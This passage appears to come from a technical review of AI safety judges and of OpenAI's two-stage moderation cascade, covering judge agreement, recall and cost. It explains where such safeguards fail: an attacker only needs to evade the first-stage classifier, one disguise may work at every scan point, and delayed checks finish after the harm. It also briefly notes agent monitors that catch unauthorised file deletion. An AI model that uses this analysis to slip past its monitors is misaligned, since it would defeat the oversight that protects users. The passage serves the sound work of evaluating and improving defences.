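| JailbreakBench judge | 0.615 | 0.835 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.752 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.499 |

The Claude judge's score rises from 0.319 on the full set to 0.999 after filtering for agreement, although its verdicts do not change. Most of its flags on the full set were false alarms, meaning that most of the other judges did not flag the same conversation, and the filter removes these conversations.

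All seven voting judges have a precision of exactly 1.000 on the subset, which means that none of them flagged a conversation the subset counts as safe. The researchers acknowledge that this results from how they built the subset. Classifiers without a vote can still raise false alarms there. The Ettin models have precisions of about 0.90, and Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which also had no vote, has 0.098. Comparing Ettin-400M's 0.900 with the Claude judge's 0.999 is therefore unfair to the encoder.

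The researchers conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders' scores more than architecture does, because the encoders improve on the subset where judges agree. That may be true, but the improvement doesn't establish it, because judges tend to agree on easy conversations, such as a flat refusal or complete instructions for an attack. Any reasonable classifier would do better on those, even if every label in the full set were correct.

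Llama Guard 4 missed two thirds of the harmful replies even on the subset where most of the other judges agreed. Its recall there is 0.332, about the same as on the full set, so borderline cases can't explain the misses. Either its threshold for flagging a reply is far too high for these conversations, or its definition of a violation is much narrower than the other judges'.

The researchers trained one version of each Ettin encoder on all the data and another on only the conversations with high agreement. Filtering the data raised F1 on the subset from 0.800 to 0.853 for Ettin-150M and from 0.851 to 0.900 for Ettin-400M. But in their discussion, the researchers compare 0.800 for the small model with 0.894 for the large one, so the small model seems to have been trained on all the data and the large one on filtered data. If the main test did the same, the two encoders differ in training data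 as well as size.

### How much the judges agree

Fleiss' kappa among the study's judges was only 0.232. Raw agreement was much higher, because most conversations are harmless and judges agree on many of those by chance. At the rates in the first PwC table, the seven judges flagged 11% of the conversations on average. Two judges picked at random would then agree about 80% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.232 corresponds to about 85% raw agreement. The human annotators of WildGuardTest reached a kappa of 0.50 on harmful replies, which is itself modest.

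With so little agreement, accuracy mainly measures how closely a classifier matches the chosen reference. If the researchers had used the Claude judge's verdicts as labels, a quarter of the conversations would count as harmful. The AILuminate judge flags only 5.1%, so even if the Claude judge agreed with every flag, the AILuminate judge's recall would be 20% and its F1 0.34. The same verdicts that put it first in the published ranking would make it look like a poor classifier.

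A majority vote doesn't remove this problem. It gives a 4–3 split the same harmful label as a unanimous verdict, so replacing one judge could change many of the labels. The judges can also share a mistake, for instance if several of them treat a vague and useless answer as compliance. The majority label would then be wrong, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn the mistake.

People seem able to agree more closely than these judges do, at least on some material. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreaks, and the experts agreed about 95% of the time. The team added 100 harmless examples and compared six classifiers with the experts' majority verdict.

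| Classifier | Agreement with experts | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with written instructions | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 with written instructions | 90.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 9.1% | 64.2% |

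Measured against the human labels, prompted judges were again ahead, but Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, came within three points (nine examples) of the best judge, which has 70 billion. Differences in labeling may therefore account for much of the large gap between prompted judges and Llama Guards in PwC's test, although Chao and colleagues tested older versions on far fewer conversations.

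A judge that agrees well with people on one set of replies may not do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on replies to attacks.

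## OpenAI's two-stage moderation: small classifiers first

The PwC researchers recommend encoders as a first filter, and OpenAI already runs a similar system in its own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers screen all messages and pass the relevant ones to Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that takes the same approach as gpt-oss-safeguard. This makes reasoning from a policy practical, but Safety Reasoner can't catch harms in messages that the classifiers don't pass on.

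### How the two stages work

OpenAI describes the first-stage models as small, fast and high-recall, like those behind its moderation API. They detect only whether content is about the subject. Safety Reasoner then classifies the content under a detailed taxonomy to determine how best to respond.

OpenAI has published the most detail about biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for an agent that browses the web and carries out tasks. The most important parts of its biology taxonomy are:

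- **Weaponization:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual use:** help that meaningfully advances work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the aim is a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use:** general scientific explanations.

If a user asks why the flu vaccine changes every year, the first classifier should pass the conversation on because it concerns biology, and the second model should label the answer low-risk and let the user see it. A question about a film should never reach the second model. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer, so it has several chances to catch a dangerous conversation.

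OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In testing it caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. The second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, with a precision of 64.7%, in a deliberately hard test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. OpenAI accepted the low precision to get high recall, so the system sometimes blocks safe answers.

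GPT-5 used the same two models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a version that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity and uses a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard as its second stage. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Recall and cost

A cascade catches a harmful message only if both stages flag it:

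overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on the messages passed on

Every message goes through the small model, and only some go through the large one:

cost per message = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

For example, a small model might catch 98% of harmful messages and forward 5% of all messages to a large model, which catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives. Overall recall would be 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. If the small model costs 1 unit per message and the large model costs 100, the cascade costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per message, compared with 100 for the large model alone.

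The table applies these figures to 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. It assumes that the large model has the same recall in both systems and wrongly flags 2% of the safe messages it reads.

| | Large model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the large model reads | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 88 |
| Safe messages flagged | 1,998 | 98 |
| Total cost, in units | 10,000,000 | 600,000 |

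The cascade misses two more harmful messages than the large model alone but cuts the cost by 94%. It also avoids most of the false alarms, because most safe messages never reach the large model. The reduction in false alarms would be smaller in practice, since the safe messages that do reach the large model tend to resemble harmful ones. Even if the large model wrongly flagged 10% of them, the cascade would produce 490 false alarms, about a quarter as many as the large model alone.

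The formula requires the large model's recall on the messages it receives. If the 90% came from a test on all harmful messages, overall recall could be between 88% and 90%. It would be 88% if the two models missed entirely different messages, and 90% if the large model also missed everything the small one did.

For the same reason, multiplying OpenAI's two published recalls for biology (0.960 × 0.838, or 80%) doesn't give the recall of its cascade. The first figure covers all biology content, most of it presumably harmless, and the second comes from a much harder test. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognise as biology than ordinary ones, or harder if the user disguises them.

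For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the whole cascade on a set of difficult cases, and the cascade caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI reports no false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how many legitimate researchers the system blocks.

In the cybersecurity category, checking both the prompt and the reply caught 80.6% of cases, less than a point more than checking the reply alone (79.8%). Checking the prompt alone caught 74.9%. If these figures cover the same conversations and the misses were independent, checking both would have caught 1 − 0.251 × 0.202, or about 95%. The system therefore seems to miss mostly the same conversations at both points.

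OpenAI says an attacker would have to get past the model's own refusals and every layer of system protection. Within the cascade, however, an attacker only has to evade one of the two stages. If the first classifier doesn't classify a request as biology-related, the request never reaches the reasoning model. Scanning at several points helps, but it helps less if the same disguise works at each point.

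### The share of compute

Safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. Some of that compute may go to images and video, because Safety Reasoner also checks the outputs of OpenAI's image generator and its video model Sora 2 step by step.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of messages the first stage passes on, so the compute needed to review every message is unknown. If 16% of total compute covered reviewing one message in five, reviewing all of them would take 80 units of compute for every 84 used on everything else.

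The share of conversations passed to the large model depends on how common the subject is. If 3% of conversations concerned biology, a classifier with the published recall and precision would pass on 3.9% of all conversations (3% × 0.960 / 0.737). A classifier for a more common subject, such as money or health, would pass on far more, even if dangerous requests were just as rare.

### Checks that finish after the reply

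Even when few messages reach the reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, the users who sent them would have to wait for its verdict. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs it asynchronously, so that the user gets the reply without waiting and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards.

The system cards describe several compromises between speed and safety. If OpenAI has flagged a developer's end user, it may hold back GPT-5's output to that user until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, the monitor runs while the model writes and interrupts it if necessary. The larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers for higher-risk uses that read the chat model's internal activations. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the reply pauses until a separate check determines whether it can continue.

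Harm can occur before a delayed check finishes. GPT-6 Astra has a separate monitor that runs while the model works and checks for actions the user didn't authorise, such as deleting files. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it does so. With ChatGPT agent, users could briefly see forbidden biology content in a summary of the agent's reasoning even when the system blocked the final answer.

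A late verdict is more useful against some harms than others. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need help over weeks or months, so banning the account after a few messages could still prevent the harm. For a user in a suicidal crisis, the first reply may matter most, so a check that finishes after they have read it may come too late.

### A new rule may never be applied

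The main advantage of a model like Safety Reasoner is that an operator can make it screen for a new kind of harm by writing a rule. In a cascade, that rule has no effect on messages the small model doesn't pass on to the larger one.

Suppose an operator uses a small model to select messages about biology for a large model to check, then adds a rule against advice on evading sanctions. The large model might catch 90% of messages that break the new rule if it received them all. But if the small model passes on only 5% of them, overall recall for the rule is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. The operator could test the large model alone, measure 90% recall, and wrongly conclude that the service now covers sanctions.

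Policy changes within a subject are much easier to handle. If OpenAI moved a laboratory technique from low-risk to high-risk dual use, the first classifier would already be passing on conversations about it. This is a good reason to have the first stage look for a subject instead of a harm. A classifier trained to find only dangerous biology would have learned the old boundary and might not pass on conversations that the new rule covers.

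Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safeguards extend to new threats within biology. The current safeguards focus on known pathogens, so OpenAI created six tasks to represent threats from novel ones. In an early test, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers wrote while attempting these tasks. The test covered one kind of new threat in a subject that the first stage already recognises, so it provides little evidence about new subjects.

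Escalating only the difficult messages has the same weakness. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a large guard model only for inputs that a smaller one is likely to get wrong. GLiNER Guard's cascade similarly escalates cases where the encoder has low confidence. Both systems may treat a message that breaks only a new rule as an easy, safe case.

### Ways to widen coverage

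The simplest remedy is to broaden the first stage. An operator can lower its threshold, or add classifiers and pass on anything that at least one of them flags, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6. Two classifiers that each catch 90% of the messages on a subject would together catch 99% if their misses were independent. The large model would then have more messages to process. If the first stage passed on 15% of messages, the cascade in the example would take 16 units per message instead of 6.

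Lowering the threshold of a biology classifier is a poor way to find advice on sanctions, though. An operator could instead use a small model that takes categories or a policy as input, such as GLiGuard or PolicyLM, and add the new rule to both stages at once. There is little evidence on how well these models handle unfamiliar harms, so the operator would need to measure how many relevant messages the first stage passes to the second.

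Random sampling can reveal what the first stage misses. In the example, sending the large model 1% of the 95,000 messages that the small model held back adds 950 checks and raises the cost from 6 to about 7 units per message. If 0.1% of all messages involved sanctions and the small model forwarded 5% of those to the large model, the sample would contain about one of the missed messages. At a 2% false-positive rate, the large model would also wrongly flag about 19 messages in the sample.

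Sampling is therefore mainly useful for large services or over long periods. With 10 million messages, the same sample would yield roughly 2,000 flags, of which about 85 would be correct. People would have to check the flags, but the correct ones would be enough to estimate how much the first stage misses. The sample itself prevents very little harm because it covers only 1% of the messages that the first stage did not pass on to the second stage.

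The operator can also retrain the small model on the large model's labels, which requires much less human labelling. Iris Content Guard shows that a classifier can learn a policy well from language models' labels. But if the large model labels only the messages that the small model passes on to it, the labels include none of the small model's misses, and retraining may not close the gap. The training data should therefore include randomly sampled messages or written examples of the new harm. The small model will also learn any systematic mistakes in the large model's labels.

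Retraining the first-stage classifiers also brings back the delay that Safety Reasoner was meant to avoid, because a rule on a new subject may not work properly until the retraining is finished.

Reports from outside can reveal other gaps. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI collects jailbreaks from social media, production traffic and a bug bounty. Its staff check whether each attack got past the automated systems, then patch any gaps they find. This process may miss harms that nobody has thought to test for.

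### When one model is better

In October 2026, ROOST and the moderation company Musubi published a guide to choosing safety models and routing messages between them. Ponak and colleagues say it covers when to pass messages from a small model to a larger one, how to set thresholds, and when a single model is better than a cascade. The guide compares models on accuracy on the operator's own policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed, and how easily the operator can steer the model as the policy changes.

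If the large model costs 100 times as much as the small one, a cascade is cheaper than running the large model on every message as long as it passes on less than 99% of them. If the large model costs only twice as much, the cascade has to pass on less than half. GLiNER Guard's cascade sent 58% of replies to its decoder at the stricter threshold, so it would save money only if the decoder cost more than about 2.4 times as much as the small model.

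Cheap models that read a policy further weaken the case for a cascade. At Zentropi's listed price, checking a million messages with CoPE-B-S1 costs $6, so a first stage could save at most $6 per million. That would hardly pay for maintaining a second model, setting another threshold and looking for missed messages. Some companies also build single-pass guards for their own products. Mistral made Shieldstral partly to moderate inputs and outputs in Vibe, according to Ponak in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*.

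One model is also simpler when policies change often, because a new rule immediately applies to every message. A cascade makes more sense when traffic is heavy, the relevant subjects are rare and stable, and the final decision needs a model too slow or expensive to run on every message. OpenAI's moderation of biology content fits these conditions well.

Musubi has a commercial interest in this advice. It published the guide to mark the launch of PolicyLM-1.7B, and the guide shows how to combine that model with others for live chat. The four points are sensible whichever model an operator chooses, but the recommendation of PolicyLM needs independent testing. When the guide came out, Ponak and colleagues invited operators to try their own policies on PolicyLM and other open models at a workshop planned for 27 October.
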